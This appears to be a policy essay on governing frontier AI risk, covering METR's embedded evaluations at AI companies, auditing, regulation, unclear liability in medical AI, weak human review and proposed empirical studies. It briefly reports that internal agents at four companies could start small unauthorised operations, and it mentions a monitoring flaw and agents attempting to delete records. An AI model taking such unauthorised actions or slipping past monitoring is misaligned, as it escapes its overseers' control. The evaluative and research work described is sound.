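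AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators assess the models they use internally. From February to March 2026, METR examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that agents at all four companies could start small unauthorised operations, but were too incompetent at key steps to do meaningful damage at the time.

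METR and another research group, Redwood Research, had much poorer access when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI later dismissed METR's technical contact, for reasons the two sides dispute.

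In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can redact non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

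METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions mattered. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the headline finding that AI may be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. But METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether it chose the right one. In the four-company review, by contrast, METR said it had seen no redacted information important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Secrecy may become a larger problem as evaluators move from assessing safeguards to assessing commercially valuable research.

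OpenAI has promised similar access, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the agreements the company signed with four assessors in November fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. Mowshowitz still praises the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

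Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything. In Bovens's terms, METR can ask questions and pass judgement, but the main consequence it can bring about is bad publicity. Its work still has some value, because it found real weaknesses and told the public how much it wasn't allowed to say. The comparison with accountants is fair as a goal, but few people outside this small field can do the work now.

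An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic considers pooled or government funding better. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but it also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may not want to alarm them.

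### Auditors

An evaluator may look for anything dangerous, while an auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard and states how far others can rely on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

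In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best existing practice reached only the lowest level. METR has since gained deeper access through its work inside companies, but mostly to a small part of what each company does.

METR, for example, reviewed a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that the risk from AI automating its research was low. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the review anticipated. A reviewer can therefore influence a company's published reasoning without legal power over the company.

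An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. Such an audit can reveal that a company ignored its framework, but is less likely to reveal that the framework was too weak.

A developer that picks and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose to limit this through standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms.

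### Regulators and courts

The European Commission has much stronger powers than any evaluator. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are new, so there is little enforcement to judge them by. They may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

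California covers internal use more directly. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials get regular information this way, but the developers write the summaries themselves.

Courts can force AI companies to hand over documents and executives to testify, and they don't depend on those companies for access or money. But they usually act only after something has gone wrong and somebody has sued. California's pending lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, seeks an injunction and civil penalties.

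This power can also discourage companies from inviting scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company might decide it is safer never to commission such a report. As long as outside assessment is voluntary, careful companies are at a disadvantage to careless ones, because companies that commission assessments create evidence that others can use against them.

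### Where American rules direct their attention

Regulators can also miss a risk because nobody wrote a rule about it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looked for such gaps in 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model recorded which of 14 economic sectors and 24 risks each document covered, and whether the coverage was brief or detailed. Hung and colleagues then compared the results with the Delphi study, in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk.

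Hung and colleagues' basic measure converts the experts' five-point rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts the share of documents on a risk that also mention the sector. For example, a sector with the highest rating that appears in 20% of the documents on fraud scores 1 minus 0.2, or 0.8. A second measure also accounts for how many of those mentions are detailed. The same sector would score about 0.70 if 40% of them were detailed and 0.86 if none were. To get one figure per sector, they combined the scores for all 24 risks, giving extra weight to large mismatches.

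Finance and health care had the largest mismatches on the second measure. The experts typically rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 of the 684 documents (14%) mentioned it. Health care appeared in 25%, public administration in 57% and national security in 61%. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described clear measures against it. Only nine documents mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting, and one of those did so in detail.

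Hung and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that banks and hospitals lack regulation. The collection mostly leaves out general laws, and both sectors have many. A bill that never passed counts the same as a major executive order. The researchers also relied on a language model that an earlier project had compared with human reviewers on only six documents. The scores therefore measure official attention and are useful mainly for deciding where to look next. In finance, for instance, someone could check whether existing fraud rules specify who must act when a customer's AI agent sends money to a criminal.

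### How duties get lost between developer, deployer and user

Some documents in the collection call for several departments to work together on AI security without saying which of them must do what. Responsibility is similarly unclear along the chain of companies that build and use an AI system. Bovens calls this the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that outsiders can't tell who should answer for it.

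Suppose a vendor adapts a developer's general-purpose model to sort chest X-rays by urgency. A hospital buys the tool and decides how suspicious an image must look to count as urgent. The tool puts a patient's scan at the bottom of the list, and nobody sees the tumour for six months. The developer had told its customers to test medical uses themselves. The vendor had done so, with images from other hospitals. The hospital had relied on the regulator's approval, and the radiologist did not see the scan in time. All of them may have followed their own rules, but nobody was required to test the tool on images from this hospital's machines.

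People who work with medical AI recognise this gap. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) reports 40 interviews with 35 people in English healthcare, including 17 regulators, seven technology developers and six clinicians. Interviewees worried about the gap between a product's approval and its use in a particular place. Hospitals have different machines and take X-rays in different ways, so a tool that works in one may fail in another. One regulator wanted hospitals to be as rigorous in deploying a tool as its makers were in developing it.

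Few organisations seem to have divided the duties clearly. Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical software, surveyed clinicians for *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*. Only 22% of those who knew of their organisation's AI policies said the policies set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools. The confusion affects staff as well as patients. Bier and colleagues describe a study of finance professionals that identified unclear responsibility for AI-driven decisions as a separate source of stress.

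Bovens lists four ways for a forum to deal with the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member equally, or each person according to what they did. The last is fairest, but it requires good records of who did what. For the X-ray tool, it is probably most practical to make the hospital answer to the patient first and let it recover costs from the vendor and the developer. But the hospital knows least about the model, so this would be fair only if its contract entitled it to test results, warnings about changes, and reports of failures elsewhere.

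### People who are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes

When nobody else in the chain is clearly responsible, the duty often falls on the person using the system. American and European authorities and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them (BMJ Future Health, 2026). AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, calls the clinician "the final filter". In practice, AI agents in healthcare still work under near-total human oversight, according to *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), which is based on interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users.

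How much protection human review gives depends on whether the reviewers check the AI's answers independently. Suppose 1,000 patients have a tumour and an AI tool misses 50 of them. A radiologist who reads every scan afresh might catch 40 of the 50, leaving ten missed tumours. A radiologist who trusts the tool and mostly confirms its answers might catch five, leaving 45. The hospital's records would look the same in both cases, with a doctor's approval on every scan.

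Macrae's interviewees gave several reasons why supervision may be weaker than it looks. A common safeguard sends a case to a human when the system's confidence is low, but a neural network can be highly confident and wrong. A tool that finds no abnormality may not recognise one that is there. Staff also need training in supervising a system, which is different from learning to operate a device. One developer nevertheless considered the risks minimal because "no one is going to deploy AI without supervision".

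The interviews took place between 2019 and 2021, and many concerned tools for reading medical images, so they provide little evidence about chatbots. Macrae also mapped kinds of risk without measuring how often each occurs. But the problems of supervision don't depend on a particular model, and they may get worse as systems improve, because people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

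A 2026 study in the journal *Risk Analysis* uses the term "agentic loafing" for clinicians merely ratifying AI's judgements instead of using it as a tool. The Society for Risk Analysis' *New Research Identifies “Agentic Loafing”* (2026) attributes this to pressure to perform, hierarchies in which people can pass responsibility on, and the authority that numbers lend to a decision. When something goes wrong, clinicians can blame the algorithm, and no single party is responsible. The researchers call this "risk evaporation".

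The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers analysed 11 podcast episodes with experts and checked the themes against eight white papers from organisations such as the OECD and McKinsey, but they didn't observe any clinicians. The 80% to 90% agreement between the two sets of sources may only mean that people who discuss healthcare AI in public share the same worries. The study also offers a score from 0 to 5 for a hospital unit's risk of loafing, but somebody would need to test whether units with high scores miss more errors.

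It is also unclear whether clinicians escape the blame. According to a *JAMA Health Forum* paper covered by Medical Economics, AI assistance could increase doctors' legal risk and emotional strain. Hospitals may differ: managers at some may blame the software, which leaves nobody accountable for the mistake, while managers at others may blame whoever signed last, which makes a doctor accountable for a system that somebody else chose and configured.

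Hospitals can test how well their supervision works. One clinician suggested to Macrae that hospitals keep auditing 10% of images. In the tumour example, a perfect second reader would find on average one missed case in that sample if the radiologists were reading the scans independently, and four or five if they were merely confirming the tool's results. Hospitals could also insert scans with known tumours that the tool misses. Counting how often doctors overrule the tool would be less informative, since they may rarely disagree with it simply because it is usually right.

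### Should outsiders have stronger powers?

Nuclear plants, banks and meat producers must let inspectors in. Charnock and colleagues propose similar inspections for frontier AI companies, at first by agreement. Evaluators would work inside each company continuously, see what comparable employees can see, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They would take serious concerns to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if the board failed to act.

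The case for making this compulsory is that the companies that most need inspection are the least likely to invite it. A legal duty would also remove the disadvantage that careful companies face when they create evidence about themselves.

Cost is a fairly weak objection to inspecting the largest developers. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Inspections also take up engineers' and lawyers' time, which would be a greater burden for a small developer, so a law could exempt companies below a certain size, as California's does for its heaviest duties.

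Secrecy is a better objection, because an evaluator who learns how a company trains its models could help a competitor or a hostile government. But other industries have dealt with this risk. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable rooms with read-only access, and some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. On-site inspection can be safer than remote testing, since nobody has to send access credentials over the internet.

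Companies can also share confidential evidence without making it public. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a shorter version. If a regulator could read what Anthropic removed from METR's November report, someone with legal powers could check METR's reasoning, and Anthropic would still keep its secrets from competitors.

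The shortage of experts is the hardest problem to solve. If a law required permanent inspection teams next year, it would probably produce many inspectors who could check documents but few who could find a flaw like the one in Anthropic's monitoring. AI can't yet make up for the shortage. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

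Governments could therefore start with a few companies and a narrow subject, such as how developers monitor their own agents. The evaluators could stay the same at first, but the law would fund them through a levy on all large developers, have a public body assign them, and bar companies from ending an inspection because they disliked the findings.

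## A research agenda for the governance of AI risk

Proposals for inspections, reporting deadlines and separate risk owners rest on assumptions about what makes an organisation act on a danger, and few people have tested those assumptions on AI companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in February 2026 by Ziosi and colleagues, is probably the most complete list of what researchers still need to find out. It contains 39 problems, and none of its 29 authors lists a frontier developer as an affiliation.

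### Thirty-nine open problems

Ziosi and colleagues followed the stages of ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 and reviewed the literature on each. For every topic, they describe normal practice in risk management, what frontier AI makes harder, and which questions remain open. They name the people best placed to work on each problem and say whether it arises because scientists have not agreed on an answer, because AI conflicts with established risk management, or because organisations are failing to do what most people already agree on. The agenda contains no solutions because the researchers think people closer to each situation can design better ones.

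| Stage | No scientific consensus | Conflict with established risk management | Poor implementation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Identification | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mitigation | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 8 | 19 | 12 | 39 |

Only eight of the 39 problems mainly involve a lack of scientific consensus, so better experiments on models wouldn't address most of them. Few of the problems concern evaluation, the stage at which someone decides whether a risk is acceptable, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that a short list can mean people understand an area too poorly to say what its problems are.

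Researchers have not agreed, for example, on how to make machine unlearning last. Unlearning aims to remove a dangerous capability from a trained model. Current methods suppress the capability in most situations, but a determined user can bring it back with the right prompts or some further training.

Safety cases, which British nuclear operators must write, illustrate a conflict with established practice. Engineers developed them for mature technology, and they are less useful when hazards are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. An AI developer could write a well-argued safety case and still leave out a hazard nobody had thought of.

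Many developers publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits, but the cards are poorly implemented. Studies cited in the agenda found that developers were least likely to fill in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact.

Some of the labels are debatable. Ziosi and colleagues classify the lack of a common baseline for marginal risk as poor implementation. Developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. But using one baseline consistently wouldn't necessarily keep risk down. If each new model added 10% to the risk posed by the riskiest model already on the market, the risk would be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, although no single increase would look alarming. Preventing this would require an absolute limit, like those nuclear regulators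 set, so the problem could equally count as a conflict with established risk management. The label matters because it suggests who should fix the problem and how.

AI developers are among those named as best placed to help with 37 of the 39 problems. The two exceptions concern the independence of outside assessors and companies that game regulatory categories. Affected people or civil society groups are named for only six problems. Relying on developers is sensible because they have the models and the records, but it means that progress depends on companies with a stake in the answers.

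### What the agenda and other reviews leave out

The agenda leaves out communication and consultation, monitoring and review, and recording and reporting, which Campos and colleagues, among others, group under "risk governance". Ziosi and colleagues say they left these out to keep the scope manageable. They intend to keep updating the online version, which still omitted these areas in July 2026, and say later versions may cover them.

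The omission is smaller than it sounds, because three of the 39 problems concern monitoring after release, and others cover incident reporting, stakeholder involvement and the independence of assessors. But nearly all the problems are about how to do something better, and none is about whether, for example, a company with separate assessors makes different decisions from one without. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a related agenda, includes assessing whether governance measures work, but it concentrates on technical analysis and tools.

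Older research offers little empirical evidence on how organisations govern their own AI. For *AI governance*, a 2023 review, Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues searched for work on this subject and found 1,071 records. After screening and a citation search, they kept 68 papers, all published between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 61 were conceptual, four were literature reviews and only three were empirical. The gaps they identified included how organisations implement AI governance and whether ethical principles and regulation have any effect. They called for empirical research on what organisations do in practice.

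Their figures are now dated, and their selection rules may have slightly exaggerated the imbalance, because they left out medical databases, where empirical studies are common, and based a paper's quality score partly on citations. Even so, three studies out of 68 is very few for a field that was already recommending ethics boards and audits.

Risk researchers have since turned to AI, but not mainly to its governance. Bier and colleagues (2025) introduced a special issue of *Risk Analysis* on AI and risk. Of its 14 papers, roughly seven use AI or related models to analyse other risks, such as leaks in tunnels or accidents at sea. The rest study risks posed by AI systems, from stress among finance professionals to a takeover by language models. None is chiefly about the institutions that govern AI, though some give advice on governance, and Macrae's healthcare study included interviews with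 regulators. This summary excludes the second volume, which Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues introduced in March 2026.

### Five questions that researchers could test

These gaps suggest five questions and the study designs below. None of the works cited proposes them, and all the figures for the proposed studies are invented.

| Question | Data needed | Who holds the data | Result that would count against the theory |
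|---|---|---|---|
| Does separating assessors from decision-makers change release decisions? | Evidence on each model, the assessment and the decision | Developers; researchers can also write their own test cases | Separate teams release just as many dangerous models, or block safe ones just as often as dangerous ones |
| Does concern assessment change thresholds? | Thresholds before and after the assessment, with reasons | Developers and standards bodies | Thresholds move no more than they do after an ordinary technical briefing |
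| Which reporting rules shorten disclosure? | Dates of each incident, its discovery and the report | Regulators, developers and vendors | Delays shrink just as much where no new rule applies |
| Do outside auditors find faults that companies miss? | Lists of faults, with dates and severity | Companies and their auditors | A fresh team of the company's own staff finds just as many serious faults |
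| Do near misses predict serious failures? | Monthly counts of both, and of how much people use the system | Companies that build or use AI agents | Near misses predict failures no better than the amount of use does |

### Separate assessors and release decisions

IRGC expects separating assessment from decision-making to make assessments more objective. A developer can't easily test this on itself, because it makes few major releases and much else changes between them. Researchers could instead recruit risk professionals and give them realistic files of evidence, half of which describe a model with a serious danger that a careful reader could find. In one group, each participant would both assess a model and decide whether to release it, with a bonus for launching on time. In the other group, participants would work in pairs. One would write the assessment for a fixed fee, and the other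 would decide whether to release the model, with the same launch bonus.

Suppose the people who do both jobs release 50% of the dangerous models, and the separated pairs release 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, researchers would need about 93 decisions on dangerous models in each group. Each participant could judge several files, but this would reduce the number of recruits by less than expected because one person's decisions tend to resemble one another. Participants would also have to judge safe models, because otherwise a group that blocked everything would appear to perform perfectly.

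Assessors also disagree for reasons unrelated to money. Mundt and Thompson, in *Risk Analysis* (2026), describe how expert bodies drew on largely the same ten or so studies but reached different conclusions about formaldehyde. Several classified it as a cause of myeloid leukaemia, while two European bodies thought this unlikely. The experiment would therefore need many assessors for each file and random assignment to the two groups.

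If separation made no difference, that would count against IRGC's claim about objectivity but not its claim about accountability, because separation would still make it clearer who made which judgement. A positive result would need checking, because a bonus of a few hundred dollars is a poor substitute for shares in an AI company. Developers' records could help with this, especially records of decisions to use a model internally. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about such decisions than about public releases, although developers often use their most advanced systems internally first.

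### Concern assessment and thresholds

A study of medical AI in China, by Wang, Deng and colleagues in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*, comes close to a concern assessment and shows that one doesn't have to be enormous. They drew eight possible concerns from 1,618 news articles, narrowed these to six by interviewing 21 patients, and then surveyed 396 patients. The survey used conjoint analysis, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways, and their choices reveal how much each difference matters to them. Data quality accounted for 30% of the weight, privacy and security for 29.5%, and liability for only about 7%. These weights depend partly on the options in the survey. For instance, if every option protects privacy fairly well, privacy will seem less important.

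To test whether concern assessments change safety decisions, researchers could work with several developers of companion chatbots. Safety staff would first write down provisional thresholds, such as how long a minor may use the chatbot each day, or how many worrying messages a child can send before the chatbot directs them to human help. For a randomly chosen half of these decisions, staff would then read a concern assessment based on parents and teenagers. For the rest, they would read a technical briefing of the same length. Different staff should handle the two halves, because what they learn about one threshold would otherwise influence the others.

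Staff may change a threshold only because they think they ought to, which doesn't necessarily make it better. To test whether it is, researchers could show the old and new thresholds to other parents and teenagers, without saying which is which, and ask which they would accept. If the parents and teenagers had no preference, the assessment would have changed the company's decision without bringing it closer to what people want.

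### Reporting rules and delays

Economists often estimate a law's effect by comparing changes over time in the places or industries it covers with changes in those it doesn't. The EU's staggered deadlines will make this possible, though that isn't their purpose. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring start in December 2027, eight months before the rules for AI in regulated products.

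Suppose the typical delay between discovering an incident and reporting it falls from 60 days to 20 among vendors of hiring and credit-scoring tools, and from 60 to 50 over the same months among makers of lifts and machinery. The new rule would then account for about 30 days of the vendors' 40-day reduction, because the makers' delays fell by ten days without it. Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so researchers should analyse them separately.

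This method can produce precise answers that are hard to believe. Another paper in the March issue of *Risk Analysis* applied a version of it to data from 2000 to 2023 and concluded that emissions trading significantly reduces physical climate risks. But cutting emissions in one country affects the climate everywhere, so a difference in risk between countries with and without trading may have another cause. The paper suggests that trading may also reduce risk through adaptation and finance. This is possible, but countries that adopt trading may also be the ones that would build better flood defences without it.

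For AI incidents, researchers should measure the time before discovery as well as the time after it. In the Medicare breach, discovery took longer than disclosure, and a deadline that starts at discovery might give a company a reason to look less. Such a deadline could shorten the time from discovery to disclosure without warning victims any earlier, if companies also took longer to discover incidents.

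The comparison would show whether a deadline works, but not which kind of rule works best. To find that out, a regulator could ask randomly chosen companies for a one-page initial report and others for a full one, and see which group reports sooner. It should also record what companies do next, because a quick report is of little use if nobody acts on it. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response.

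### What outside auditors add

METR's employee found weaknesses at Anthropic that the company hadn't known about, but nobody knows what one of Anthropic's own engineers would have found in the same three weeks. A fair test would give an outside team and a fresh team of company staff the same time, tools and access. If both teams found the same number of serious faults, the benefit would come from the extra effort rather than from independence. Independence might still affect whether anyone publishes the faults.

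Comparing the lists can also give a rough estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose the company's staff find 40 faults, and the auditors, who haven't seen that list, find 30, including 20 of the same ones. The auditors found half of the faults on the company's list. If they also found half of all the faults, the total is 60. The two teams have found 50, so about ten remain. If the lists shared 28 faults instead, the estimated total would be about 43, and the auditors would have added only two to the company's list.

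Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake. It assumes that every fault is equally easy to find, which is certainly false here. Both teams will tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. To check, a few trusted engineers could plant subtle faults in a test copy of the system beforehand and see how many each team finds.

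The same design could show how much access auditors need. Some teams could be limited to sending prompts, while others could also read logs and talk to engineers. Knowing how many more faults each level of access reveals would help both sides decide whether the extra access is worth the added risk of theft and leaks.

### Near misses as warnings

Regulators who ask for reports of near misses assume that small failures help predict large ones. In the 2025 special issue of *Risk Analysis*, Madsen, Dillon and Morris tested this assumption on US Coast Guard records from 2007 to 2022. Recent near misses on a waterway helped predict serious casualties there, and their models were 92% to 99.9% accurate. But accuracy is a weak measure when accidents are rare. If only 1% of waterways have a serious accident in a given month, always predicting "no accident" is right 99% of the time. A similar study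 of AI should therefore report how many of the serious failures its models predicted.

Frontier developers have too few serious failures to test whether near misses predict them, but thousands of businesses use AI agents to answer customers or write code. A near miss might be an agent that tries to delete a customer's records before a safeguard stops it. Researchers could use one month's near misses at these businesses to predict the next month's serious failures. Careful companies may record more near misses and have fewer serious failures, so researchers would have to measure how thoroughly each company looks for near misses. Otherwise they might mistake frequent near misses for a sign of safety.

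### Does AI change too fast for such studies?

A serious objection to studies that only observe developers is that the models, companies and laws may all have changed by the time the results are published. If five developers each made six major release decisions a year, researchers would need more than six years to observe the 186 decisions required by the release study, and longer still because only some of the models would be dangerous. An experiment with prepared files could produce the same number of decisions in a few months.

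The objection is weaker for studies of people than for studies of models. Bonuses, deadlines and the fear of annoying a superior affected decisions about beef and space shuttles long before they affected decisions about AI, and the release of a new model every few months won't change that quickly. The objection is stronger for the audit study, because the faults that auditors can find this year may not be the ones that matter next year. Companies could repeat that study annually with the same design, so that its results describe a trend. If AI systems take over most of the assessing, researchers will have to repeat the release experiment with AI assessors, since they may not respond to incentives as people do.

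Waiting to learn from disasters would take longer than any of these studies. Gürkan Sin, also in the March issue of *Risk Analysis*, examined 39 major accidents involving ammonium nitrate, an explosive fertiliser, between 1916 and 2022. Sin found no sign that the risk of catastrophe had fallen, despite repeated improvements to guidelines and technology. Nobody wants to learn from a century of AI disasters, so researchers have to measure what comes before a disaster, such as release decisions, delays and undiscovered faults. But improving these may not prevent the worst outcomes, which could arise in ways nobody was measuring.

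Access may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Researchers can run the release experiment without any company's permission, and regulators can supply much of the data on reporting. But the audit study needs a willing developer or a law that requires one to take part.

The reporting study is the most urgent, because researchers need to know how long companies took to report incidents before the EU's rules applied. They can't get this from public databases of AI incidents, which rely mostly on voluntary reports and favour cases that attracted attention. Someone would have to persuade a sample of vendors to start recording dates now, because December 2027 will be too late.
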